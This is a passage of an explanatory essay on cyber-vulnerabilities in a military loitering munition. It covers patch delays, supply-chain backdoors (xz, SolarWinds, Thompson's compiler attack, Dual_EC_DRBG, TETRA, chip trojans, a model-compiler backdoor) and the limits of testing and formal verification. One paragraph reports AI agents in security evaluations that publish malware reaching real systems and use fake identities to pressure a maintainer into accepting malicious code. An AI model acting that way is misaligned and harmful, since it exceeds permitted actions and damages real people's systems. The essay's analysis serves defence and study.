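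The caution is justified because a bad patch can do far more harm in the munition than on an email server. If it makes the flight controller misread the munition's height, it could kill the people who launched it. New software often breaks functions that used to work, as the F-35 programme has found, so testers have to check the radio patch together with the camera, the recognition model and everything else that shares the processor.

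Installing the patch then adds more delay. GAO reports that some deployed systems can receive patches or new software only when they return to particular locations. A ship may be at sea for months before it reaches one. Thousands of munitions may be stored in sealed crates in several countries, and a technician would have to open each crate and connect the munition to a laptop. Army planners might reasonably decide to wait until the next scheduled inspection.

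Stanton complained that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades, and said that operators could no longer postpone patches. Patching networks faster mostly takes discipline and money, but much of the delay in patching a weapon comes from necessary testing.

### When faster discovery makes a weapon less safe

Suppose makers publish three fixes a year for flaws that affect the munition, and each fix takes four months to test and install. On average, one published flaw is unpatched in the fleet at any time. If AI discovery increases the number of fixes tenfold, as Stanton's figure might suggest, and each fix still takes four months, the average rises to ten. At that higher rate, if each fix took 21 days instead, the average would be below two.

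The delay would probably also grow. With three fixes a year, the test team can test each one as it arrives. With 30, it has to test them in batches, so a new fix waits an average of two months for the current test to finish before its own four-month test begins. Fixes then take six months on average to reach the fleet, and the average number of open flaws rises to 15.

Publishing a munition's existing flaws can make it less safe, because enemies learn about flaws they hadn't found. If the munition has 20 hidden flaws and an enemy has found one, publishing all 20 gives the enemy 19 more to use until the army installs the fixes. The patches also help the enemy, who can compare the old code with the new to see what the maker changed. The risk is small for a phone company that updates its customers' phones within days, but much greater for an army that needs half a year.

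The army would not necessarily be safer if researchers kept quiet. An enemy with a capable AI model and a copy of the software could still find many of the 20 flaws, and the army wouldn't know it had to fix them. Slow patching is therefore a problem with or without disclosure. Disclosure adds less danger if the enemy would have found many of the flaws anyway, and AI models are probably increasing the number it would find.

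After the repairs, the munition has 20 fewer flaws for the rest of its service life. The argument that defenders gain in the long run rests on such permanent repairs. A developer can look for flaws before the product leaves the factory, and an attacker can then find only those that remain. The developer also has the full source code and design documents, which an attacker often lacks. Ablon and Bogart note that when code no longer changes, each fix leaves fewer flaws in it.

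Google's Chrome team already uses its ClusterFuzz system to automatically feed unusual input to the browser and find vulnerabilities before attackers do. Anthropic similarly gave selected industry partners and open-source developers a head start by first offering its Mythos Preview model only to them. The size of that advantage depends on how long attackers take to obtain an equally good model and how many patches the developers can finish in the meantime.

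The argument is strongest for weapons still in development, because a developer can run an AI model over the code every week and fix the flaws it finds before there is a fleet to update. It assumes that developers remove flaws faster than they add them, which is uncertain if AI also helps them write far more code.

Automated repair could shorten the delay for weapons already in service, but it also carries risks. Stanton warned that an AI agent that changed a network setting might cut off a soldier's radio during a fight, and said he could not accept that risk unless people understood what the agent was doing. The same objection applies to a patch that an agent has written and tested for a munition, and someone still has to decide whether the patched weapon is safe to fly.

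For some older weapons, there may be nobody to write a patch. Ablon and Bogart point out that there is no immediate way to fix code from a software company that has gone out of business. If the munition's camera came from such a company, faster discovery would mainly help attackers, unless the army replaced the camera or stopped using the weapon.

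## How backdoors are planted in code, build tools, encryption and chips

An attacker can plant a flaw in a weapon rather than hope to find a programmer's mistake before anyone else does. Programmers write the weapon's software, a compiler turns it into instructions for a processor, a build server assembles the pieces into an update, and a chip in the weapon carries out the instructions. Someone with access to any of these steps can add a backdoor, and a reviewer who checks only an earlier step will not find it.

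### Source code: xz Utils

xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, looked after it. In October 2021 a newcomer under the name Jia Tan began to send in small improvements. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the next two years and five months from the project's code history, emails and online discussions. Tan reviewed other people's code, corrected documentation and supplied translations. In May and June 2022, two new accounts on the mailing list, probably puppets, pressed Collin to do more and to take on other maintainers. By December 2022 Tan was publishing the releases. When the project moved to GitHub, a website where developers share code, Tan set up its account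 there and so became the account's owner.

Przymus and Durieux discuss a second unfamiliar contributor, Hans Jansen, in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). In June 2023 Jansen submitted a feature that made the library slightly faster, and the backdoor later depended on it. The researchers could not tell whether Jansen was part of the attack. They found only eight malicious changes among Tan's contributions, all from 2024.

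The backdoor had two parts. Most of the code was in compressed files that looked like test data. Compression programs are tested on odd and damaged files, so a reviewer had no reason to expect these to be readable. The script that unpacked the code was missing from the public repository and existed only in the release packages, which Tan put together by hand. This difference did not look suspicious either, because release packages often contain generated files that the repository lacks.

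When a Linux distribution built its own copy of xz from the package, the script added the hidden code to the xz library. The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use the xz library itself, but several distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the program that starts services on Linux, and this modification also loaded the xz library. The hidden code then replaced a function that checks login keys. Only someone who held a particular private key could use the backdoor, which let them run commands on the machine before logging in. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

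Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor because his test machine was slow. His announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. The hidden code stayed inactive if someone started the login server by hand in the ordinary way or ran it under certain debugging tools, so a less persistent investigator could easily have concluded that nothing was wrong.

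By then the two malicious versions had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor. A month later Red Hat, a large supplier of Linux to companies, released a new version that Tan had apparently hoped would include it. Freund traced the delay to a slow step in which the hidden code searched the computer's memory. If that step had been faster, he might not have noticed it.

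In 2026, AI agents did similar things during tests, although nobody had told them to attack real people or projects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes an agent that used fake identities to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Both tests ran without the usual safeguards, but they suggest that the patient work behind the xz attack could come to require much less human effort.

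### Build systems: SolarWinds

Many US federal agencies used Orion, a network management program sold by SolarWinds. Attackers broke into the company and changed Orion while a server was building it, without altering the stored source code.

*SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate, explains how attackers planted a backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software. A small program on the build server checked every second whether a build was under way. If the server was building Orion, the program checked that one source file was the exact version the attackers expected, because a mismatch could have caused an error and made SolarWinds' developers investigate. It then replaced the file with a version that contained the backdoor, waited for the build to finish and put the original back. The inserted code also switched off compiler warnings about itself.

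A developer who opened that file would therefore normally have seen the genuine version. Customers had even less evidence of tampering, since the update came from SolarWinds and carried the company's valid digital signature. The attackers did not need to steal the signing key, because the company signed whatever its build server produced.

The SolarWinds attackers had access for months before they tried the real backdoor. SolarWinds first estimated that the break-in happened on 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021), but GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) cites the chief executive for a date as early as January 2019. The attackers inserted test code first, then tried the backdoor in February 2020. Customers could download infected updates from late March to early June.

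After installation, the backdoor did nothing for about two weeks. It then collected information about the network and contacted the attackers, who decided whether the victim was worth pursuing. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update and that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. Nine of those compromised were federal agencies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

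GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* reports that the security company FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised. The detection came about eight months after the first infected updates, and in that time nobody had found the backdoor by examining them. If the attackers had not targeted a company whose business was finding intruders, the operation could well have gone on longer.

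### Compilers: Thompson's argument

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file of numbers that a processor runs. A compiler is also a program, and developers often write it in the language it translates, so each version compiles the next.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, began his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) with a harmless example. Programmers write the vertical tab, a special character, as a short code that the compiler has to replace with the number 11. Somebody writes the 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. After that, the source can define the code in terms of itself, because the existing compiler already contains the number and copies it into the next version. The 11 is no longer in the source, but every later compiler still has it.

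A backdoor can survive in the same way:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, when it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a second password that always works. The login program's own source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can see the change.
2. He adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
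3. He compiles this source once and installs the resulting compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

From then on, the clean source of the login program compiles into a login program with the extra password, and the clean source of the compiler compiles into another compiler with both changes. The attacker needs to control the compiler only long enough to replace it once. A reviewer could read every line of source and find nothing. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015). He added that the same trick would be harder to detect in lower layers, such as processor microcode.

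Thompson apparently carried out the attack he described. *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that relies on online comments, reports that he confirmed using it inside his own organisation. According to this second-hand account, a mistake in the backdoor made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Somebody noticed, rebuilt the compiler to find the cause, and removed the backdoor by accident. The xz backdoor also had a bug. Backdoors without such bugs are probably underrepresented among the known cases.

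Attackers used a simpler form of the idea against the public in 2015, in an attack known as XcodeGhost. Developers in China downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, from unofficial websites. The copies added malicious code to iPhone apps, some of which passed Apple's review and appeared in its store. XcodeGhost did not copy itself into new versions of the tool, so developers could get rid of it by downloading Xcode from Apple.

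### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler published a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. He called it diverse double-compiling because it uses a second, different compiler and compiles the same source twice.

Suppose the prime contractor suspects compiler A, which it uses for the flight controller. It has A's source and obtains compiler T, which another company wrote independently. T can be old and slow, as long as it can compile A's source.

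| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Result if A is honest | Result if A carries Thompson's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | A's source | A again | A again, with the attack |
| First compilation | T | A's source | A1, which behaves like A but has different bytes | A1, without the attack |
| Second compilation | A1 | A's source | A2, identical to A | A2, without the attack and so different from A |

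The contractor would learn nothing by comparing A1 with A, because T and A translate the same source into different bytes. But if T and A are both clean, A1 and A both do what A's source specifies. They must then produce the same output from the same source, so A2 should match A byte for byte. If A carries the attack, it contains code that A2 lacks. The preliminary check would not have revealed that code, because a compromised compiler reproduces itself exactly.

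The test assumes that T contains no backdoor that reacts to A's source, though T may contain other backdoors. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant a suitable backdoor in both compilers, and the contractor could repeat the test with another compiler the attacker might not have thought of. Wheeler showed that the method works on a large product by using an Intel compiler to test GCC, the most widely used free compiler.

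It also assumes that the contractor has the right source and settings, that the computer running the test has not been compromised, and that A always gives the same output for the same source. A compiler that writes the time of day into its output would fail the test even if it had no backdoor. A match proves only that the binary corresponds to its source, so A would pass even if somebody had written a backdoor openly into its source.

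### Reproducible builds

A similar comparison works for programs other than compilers. In a reproducible build, developers remove everything that varies from one machine to another, such as timestamps and the order of files, so that the same source always gives the same file, byte for byte. Several parties can then build the program separately and compare the results. The developers of Debian, a large Linux distribution, have worked on reproducible builds for more than ten years.

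Comparing independent builds would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack. A second server that the attackers couldn't reach would have built Orion from the clean source and produced a different file. The check works only if at least one builder is uncompromised and somebody compares the files before customers install the update.

Reproducible builds would have helped less against the other two attacks. If every builder uses the same compromised compiler, they will all get the same compromised program, so reproducible builds need to be combined with something like Wheeler's test. With xz, distributions that started from Tan's release package could all have reproduced the backdoor. Only someone who recreated the package from the public repository would have seen that Tan's version contained an extra script, and even then the test files in the repository would have looked harmless.

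Weapons pose a further difficulty because outsiders do not have the source code. An army could ask the prime contractor for the flight controller's source code and compile it in a government laboratory, but even the contractor may have only the binary for the camera's built-in software.

### Encryption: a generator with two chosen points

An attacker who can weaken the encryption a developer relies on may not need access to the developer's code. Encryption keys are generated from random numbers, so an attacker who can predict those numbers can calculate the keys without breaking the cipher.

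Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2006 with the NSA's involvement. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding *s* copies of P together gives *s*P. Calculating *s*P is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*P to *s*.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*. In each round it does two things:

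- it replaces *s* with the x-coordinate of *s*P;
- using the new *s*, it calculates *s*Q and outputs the x-coordinate without its first 16 bits.

Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. He sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, which gives him a list of candidates for the point *s*Q. He multiplies each by *d*. For the right candidate, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, and the x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret number. He finds the right candidate by checking against a little more output, and from then on he can calculate everything the generator will produce. With the most common curve, he needs about 30 bytes of output, plus a few more for the check.

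Whoever chose the points could have arranged to know *d*, which anyone else could find only by solving the problem that nobody knows how to solve. Reviewers could see the whole algorithm and both points, but they had no way to find out whether anyone knew *d*.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out this possibility in 2007, without claiming that anyone had used it. In 2013 the New York Times reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the NSA had put a backdoor in the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator, and withdrew it in 2014. No *d* has become public, so the case against the NSA rests on those documents and on the design, which is hard to explain otherwise. The generator was also much slower than its alternatives.

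A later case involving Dual_EC_DRBG matters more for weapons. In December 2015 Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG with a point, Q, that Juniper had supplied, and in 2012 somebody had replaced that Q with another. In 2016 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues analysed the code and showed that whoever chose the new Q could have decrypted customers' traffic. The firewalls already contained the machinery for a backdoor, so the intruder could take it over by changing one constant, a change that a reviewer would have seen as one long number replacing another.

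### Encryption: the shortened key in TETRA radios

Police forces, ambulance services, railways and some armed forces use TETRA, a European radio standard. One of its ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key, but in 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue reported that the cipher reduces this key to 32 bits before using it.

Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so 48 fewer bits make the search easier by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. At an assumed speed of one billion keys per second, a full search would take:

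| Effective key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | 2.3 years |
| 80 bits | 1.2 million billion billion | 38 million years |

An attacker will, on average, find the key halfway through the search, and can search faster by using more machines. A thousand machines would try every 56-bit key in about 20 hours, but would need 38,000 years to try every 80-bit key. Midnight Blue's researchers recovered TEA1 keys within minutes on consumer hardware.

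The weakness was in the design, so whoever planted it had to control what went into the standard. Radio makers then built it into their products, and probably not all of them knew what it did. Buyers saw an 80-bit key on the data sheet. Independent researchers could not examine the algorithm for more than 25 years because ETSI, the European standards body responsible for TETRA, kept it secret. Midnight Blue had to extract the algorithm from a radio it had bought.

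ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" and said that export controls had determined the strength of the encryption. That explains why somebody weakened the cipher, but the weakness was still a backdoor, even if a government required it, because the reduction to a 32-bit key was hidden from buyers. If it had been disclosed, they could have chosen another product. Unlike the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, this one needed no secret key, so anyone with a laptop and a copy of the algorithm could use it.

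### Chips: malicious circuits

A chip designer describes a circuit in code, often buys parts of the design from other companies, and sends the result to a factory that may be in another country. An attacker at any of these firms could add a malicious circuit. Researchers have built several to see how small they could be.

In 2008 Samuel King and colleagues at the University of Illinois added 1,341 logic gates, the basic switches of a circuit, to a processor design with about 1.8 million. A specially made network message activated the extra circuit, which let the attacker log in with full rights even though the operating system and the login program contained no flaw. Anyone who had the design could in principle have found the added gates, but they made up less than 0.1% of the total.

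A chip factory can plant a backdoor by adding one tiny component. In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chip with an added component that stores electric charge. Each time a nearby wire switches, the component gains a little charge, which then leaks away. An unusual sequence of instructions switches the wire fast enough to fill the component, which then gives the attacker's program the highest level of access. Ordinary programs did not trigger the backdoor in the researchers' tests. Because the factory adds the component after the design is finished, the designers would not find it by checking their own files.

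Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can sabotage a chip without adding any components. In a design based on Intel's random number generator, they changed the impurities that determine how individual transistors conduct, and could cut the generator's unpredictability from 128 bits to 32. The wiring looked the same under a microscope, and the output still passed the usual tests of randomness. The following year another team showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but the examiner would have to grind down the chip, making it unusable.

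These laboratory results show that malicious circuits are possible, but not how common they are. The best-known claim about a real military chip is still disputed.

### The disputed case of the ProASIC3

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods announced that the ProASIC3, a chip the American company Actel sold for military, industrial and other uses, contained a backdoor. The ProASIC3 is a programmable chip, which the buyer configures for a particular task after manufacture. They said they extracted a secret key by sending commands to the chip's test connection and measuring tiny variations in its electrical activity. With the key they could read the buyer's configuration, change it or switch off its protection. An attacker would need a physical connection to the chip, or control of another device already connected to it.

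Microsemi, which had bought Actel, replied that it could not confirm or deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details. It denied that any designed feature let someone bypass a customer's security. It said the chip had an internal test facility, but that this was disabled in shipped chips and, once a customer had programmed the chip, could be opened only with that customer's passcode. It added that customers could choose a setting that blocked the facility entirely.

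Both sides agree that the chip had special access for testing, but they disagree about who could use it. The access was an ordinary maintenance feature if it always required the customer's passcode, but a backdoor if a secret factory key also worked, as the researchers claimed. That would be true even if the key was added only to make testing easier. Neither side published enough for an outsider to determine whether such a key worked. Some press reports blamed China, but the researchers had shown no evidence of that, and a test feature by the American designer is a much simpler explanation.

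### The same backdoors in the munition

Each of these attacks has a natural place in the loitering munition:

| Point of insertion | Place in the munition | What the attacker has to control | What the prime contractor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Open-source autopilot code in the flight controller | A trusted maintainer's role in the project | Years of useful contributions |
| Build system | The server that builds software for the update server | One machine on the contractor's network | Clean source and a validly signed update |
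| Compiler | The tool that compiles the flight controller's code, or the one that converts the recognition model for its processor | One copy of the tool | Clean source, and a model that passed its tests before conversion |
| Encryption | The radio link | The design of the cipher, or one constant in the generator | A radio that works with all the others |
| Chip | The flight controller's processor, the navigation receiver or the camera | The designer or the factory | A chip that passes its tests |

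A backdoor can also be planted by the compiler for the recognition model, which is easy to overlook. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) discusses ImpNet, a demonstration in which such a compiler adds a hidden branch to a clean model. The branch responds only to a very specific input, and the model remains just as accurate on ordinary ones. This could happen even if the company that supplied the model was honest, and inspecting its training pictures would not reveal the backdoor.

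The SolarWinds backdoor reported back to its operators, who could then choose their victims. An attacker would struggle to copy this method in a munition, which cannot contact anyone while it is in a crate. The attacker would have to choose in advance a trigger that will reach the munition in flight, possibly without being able to test the backdoor on a real one. If the attacker has misunderstood how the parts work together, the backdoor may never activate or may activate during a training flight.

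Targeting a particular weapon becomes harder the further the attacker is from the finished product. Someone on the contractor's build server can read the flight controller's complete code and write a backdoor for that munition alone, which the next update will carry to the whole fleet. A maintainer of the autopilot project knows the code but may not know which weapons use it. His backdoor would also reach hobby drones, whose many users might stumble on it, and perhaps his own country's weapons. Someone at a chip factory may know only that a distributor ordered 10,000 processors. A general backdoor like King's, which gives full access to whatever software the chip runs, suits an attacker with so little information, but he still has to get the message that activates it to the chip.

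Backdoors are hardest to remove where the attacker knows least about the weapon. The army can correct the autopilot code or replace a compromised update, but only after the contractor has cleaned the build server and the compiler. It has to replace a weak cipher in every munition and every operator's console at the same time, or the munitions and consoles will no longer be able to communicate. A malicious chip may have no software fix, in which case technicians would have to open every munition and replace the part, if another factory makes one that fits.

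## Why testing and code audits miss hidden flaws

Suppose the army asks the prime contractor to guarantee that the munition never arms its warhead without a command from the operator. The contractor could run a checking program on the flight controller's code, fly thousands of test missions or pay people to read every line. Each method would probably find some flaws, but none could show that no others remain.

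### Why no checker works for every program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that no checker can handle every program, always finish, and always correctly answer a non-trivial question about what the program does. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, as with "Does this program ever arm the warhead without a command?"

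The proof builds on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually finish or run forever. A perfect warhead checker would be able to tell whether any given program would arm the warhead. For any program X, a programmer could write a new program that first runs X in a sealed simulation, where X cannot touch the warhead, and then arms the warhead. The new program arms the warhead exactly when X finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether X finishes. Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every X, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

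Many particular programs can still be checked. A three-line program that switches on a lamp plainly never arms a warhead, and people have proved facts about much longer programs. Developers can write in a restricted language that makes the question easy to answer, or supply a proof with the program so that the checker only has to verify the proof. A checker can also be reliable if its users accept false alarms or answers of "don't know".

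The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, so a checker could in principle go through every state a flight controller can be in. This exception is of little practical use because even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

### How little a clean test record proves

Test flights avoid the logical problem because testers only have to watch what happens. But when nothing goes wrong, it is hard to know how much they can conclude.

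Suppose the munition fails with probability *p* on each test mission, independently of the others. The chance of *N* missions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05, so *N* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 missions without a failure, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were just under that limit, about 30 of the next 10,000 munitions would fail.

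Aircraft makers need much lower rates. According to Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the traditional requirement for life-critical systems is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, at one failure in ten billion hours, and they calculated how long testers would wait on average to see a single failure:

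| Units tested at once | Failure-free testing needed to show less than one failure in a billion hours | Average wait for one failure at one in ten billion hours (Butler and Finelli) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 342,000 years | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 34,200 years | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 3,420 years | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 34 years | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli also examined ways to shorten testing. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the developers would have reached the required rate after removing 23 bugs. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

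Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and use the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two of the three fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Perhaps programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Testing cannot establish that the versions of a very reliable system fail independently, because their joint failures would be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures are a thousand times more common than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would most likely show none.

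Cloud computing has weakened one part of their argument since 1993. A contractor that could run a million simulated flight controllers at once would accumulate three billion hours in about four months. But the result would hold only for the simulated conditions. A simulation of the Patriot that restarted every few hours, as its designers expected, could have run for billions of hours without revealing the clock error at Dhahran. Every software update also produces a different program, so strictly, the count of failure-free hours should restart from zero.

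Testing can support more modest claims. For example, testers could show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours by running 100 units for 300 hours each. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be scientifically justified.

### Why random tests do not find a trigger

All of these calculations assume that failures turn up by chance. But suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the radio software, and it activates only when the radio receives one particular 64-bit number. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, about 18 billion billion. A tester who tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and half that on average to find the right one.

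A million computers, each trying a billion triggers a second, would finish the 64-bit search in about five hours, but the attacker could choose a 128-bit trigger, which would take them 18 billion billion times as long. A billion tries a second is also optimistic for a weapon. If the testers had to use the munition's real radio, and it could handle 1,000 messages a second, even the 64-bit search would take 585 million years. The trigger might also depend on a date, a place or an earlier message, which the testers would have to get right too.

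A failure rate measured on random inputs doesn't predict how a system will respond to an input that an enemy chooses. Suppose the contractor sends the radio three million random messages and sees no failure. The rule of three correctly puts the failure rate for random messages below one in a million, and the real rate is far lower, at one in 18 billion billion. But the enemy will send the trigger deliberately.

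The same applies to accidental flaws. For example, tests that use ordinary short commands would never trigger the buffer overflow in the munition's radio.

### What reviewers can and cannot see

A trigger that is almost impossible to find by testing may be easy to spot in the source code, because the program has to check messages for it somewhere. But the contractor may have only the binary for the munition's camera. Specialists can reconstruct much of what a binary does, but the programmers' comments and most of their variable and function names are gone. Even the source code would not reveal a backdoor that a compromised compiler added.

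Reviewers also have limited time. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 28 working years to read the 9.5 million lines that GAO counted on board the F-35, and the developers would have changed many of them by then. AI models can read much faster and have already found flaws that human reviewers missed for decades. Time is therefore a less serious obstacle than it was a few years ago, at least for code the army can obtain.

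A reviewer with the code and plenty of time may still mistake a backdoor for a bug or miss it altogether. The Underhanded C Contest, founded by Scott Craver of Binghamton University, asked programmers to write backdoors that are this hard to recognize. Åkesson's *Faking Fissile Material* describes the aim as a program that would pass a code review but secretly does something evil, in a way that "can plausibly be explained away as a bug".

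In the last challenge of the Underhanded C Contest (2015), two fictional countries have agreed to disarm, and inspectors use a program to check that each country's warheads contain fissile material, such as plutonium. Contestants had to write the program so that it could be made to accept a fake, which would presumably let a country hand over a dummy and keep the real warhead. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and other threats, sponsored the challenge and helped design it.

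*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, all of high quality. NTI's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* says the judges looked for short, readable code and a believable excuse. Linus Åkesson won with a program that Craver said "looks completely innocent, simple, short and readable". It misbehaved only under realistic conditions that an adversary could arrange.

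The contest shows that dozens of people could write deniable malicious code for a modest prize (Åkesson received $1,000), and an intelligence service could offer its programmers far more money and time. The contest does not measure how often reviewers miss a backdoor, because the judges knew that every entry contained one.

### Safety standards written for accidents

DO-178C is the main standard for software in civil aircraft. It requires developers to trace code to written requirements, test it against them, and measure which parts of the code the tests have run. Developers must produce more evidence for software whose failure would be more dangerous. The standard does not require a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can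 be placed". IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety systems, recommends statistical testing but states that demonstrating extremely high reliability that way is very difficult.

Safety standards such as DO-178C were written mainly to prevent accidents. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) point out in *The HACMS program* that the safety-critical industry has traditionally assumed random, independent failures rather than attacks. Aviation has since added separate security standards, such as DO-326A, but a certificate under DO-178C alone is not evidence that anyone looked for a backdoor.

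Measuring which code the tests exercise can still help. If a programmer has added a branch that arms the warhead on a secret message, none of the tests based on requirements will exercise that branch, and the developer has to explain why it is there. The measurement would be much less useful against the missing signature check described earlier, where the munition accepts a file with no signature. That backdoor is a missing piece of code, so the tests can exercise every line of the program without revealing it.

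### Code review, static analysis and fuzzing

Developers normally combine several methods, since each finds flaws that the others miss:

| Method | How it works | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | People read the code | Odd logic, missing checks, passwords in the code | Subtle or deniable flaws, and anything outside the source |
| Static analysis | A program examines the code without running it | Known kinds of programming error, on every path through the code | Code that works as written but does the wrong thing |
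| Fuzzing | A program feeds in huge numbers of random or damaged inputs | Crashes and memory errors | Rare triggers, and misbehaviour that does not cause a crash |

Static analysis is fast enough for very large programs. Fisher and colleagues describe INFER, a tool developed by Facebook that takes four hours to analyse all the code of the company's phone apps but less than ten minutes to analyse one change. Developers have to deal with its warnings before they can add the change. To run this fast, INFER checks for only a few kinds of error, such as a program trying to use an object that isn't there. It can't detect code that would let a munition arm itself over a village unless somebody writes a rule against that in a form it can check.

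Modern fuzzers improve on blind guessing by recording which parts of the program each input reaches and building new inputs from those that reached something new. If the radio software compares a 64-bit trigger one byte at a time, such a fuzzer can find each byte separately, which takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 tries instead of 18 billion billion. An attacker can prevent this by having the software scramble the whole message before comparing it, so that a nearly correct guess reaches no more of the program than any other wrong guess. Even a fuzzer that hits the trigger may not register it, because fuzzers usually look for crashes and a munition can change its target without crashing.

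Fuzzing works best when testers can recognise a wrong answer. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, developed Csmith, which tests compilers with randomly generated programs. By 2011 he had reported 325 bugs in C compilers, including compilers that thousands of developers relied on every day.

### Formal verification and the seL4 kernel

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, under stated assumptions. The proof covers every possible input, including any that would trigger a backdoor, while testing covers only a few. Rice's theorem does not rule out such proofs, because people construct each one for a particular program and a computer only checks the steps.

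The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. seL4's developers wrote a specification of everything the kernel should do and then proved that the C code never does anything else. The proof rules out buffer overflows, for instance, because the specification doesn't allow a message to overwrite unrelated memory. The developers later proved that, on some processors and in some configurations, a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data without permission.

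Proving that code meets its specification can expose a deniable backdoor such as a missing signature check. If the specification requires the munition to reject every file without a valid signature, and the code accepts unsigned files, the proof fails at that point, whether the programmer was careless or working for a foreign intelligence service. But if the specification only requires it to reject files with invalid signatures, the proof can succeed even though the code still accepts unsigned files.

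The main drawback of proving software correct is the labour it takes. Fisher and colleagues report that the seL4 operating-system kernel took two person-years to design and write and another 11 to prove correct. The proof ran to about 480,000 lines, and the team spent nine more person-years on its tools. At 11 person-years for every 10,000 lines of code, proving the F-35's on-board software correct would take more than 10,000 person-years. Other verified programs have needed less effort per line, and better automation should reduce it further, but for now developers have to choose which parts are worth proving.

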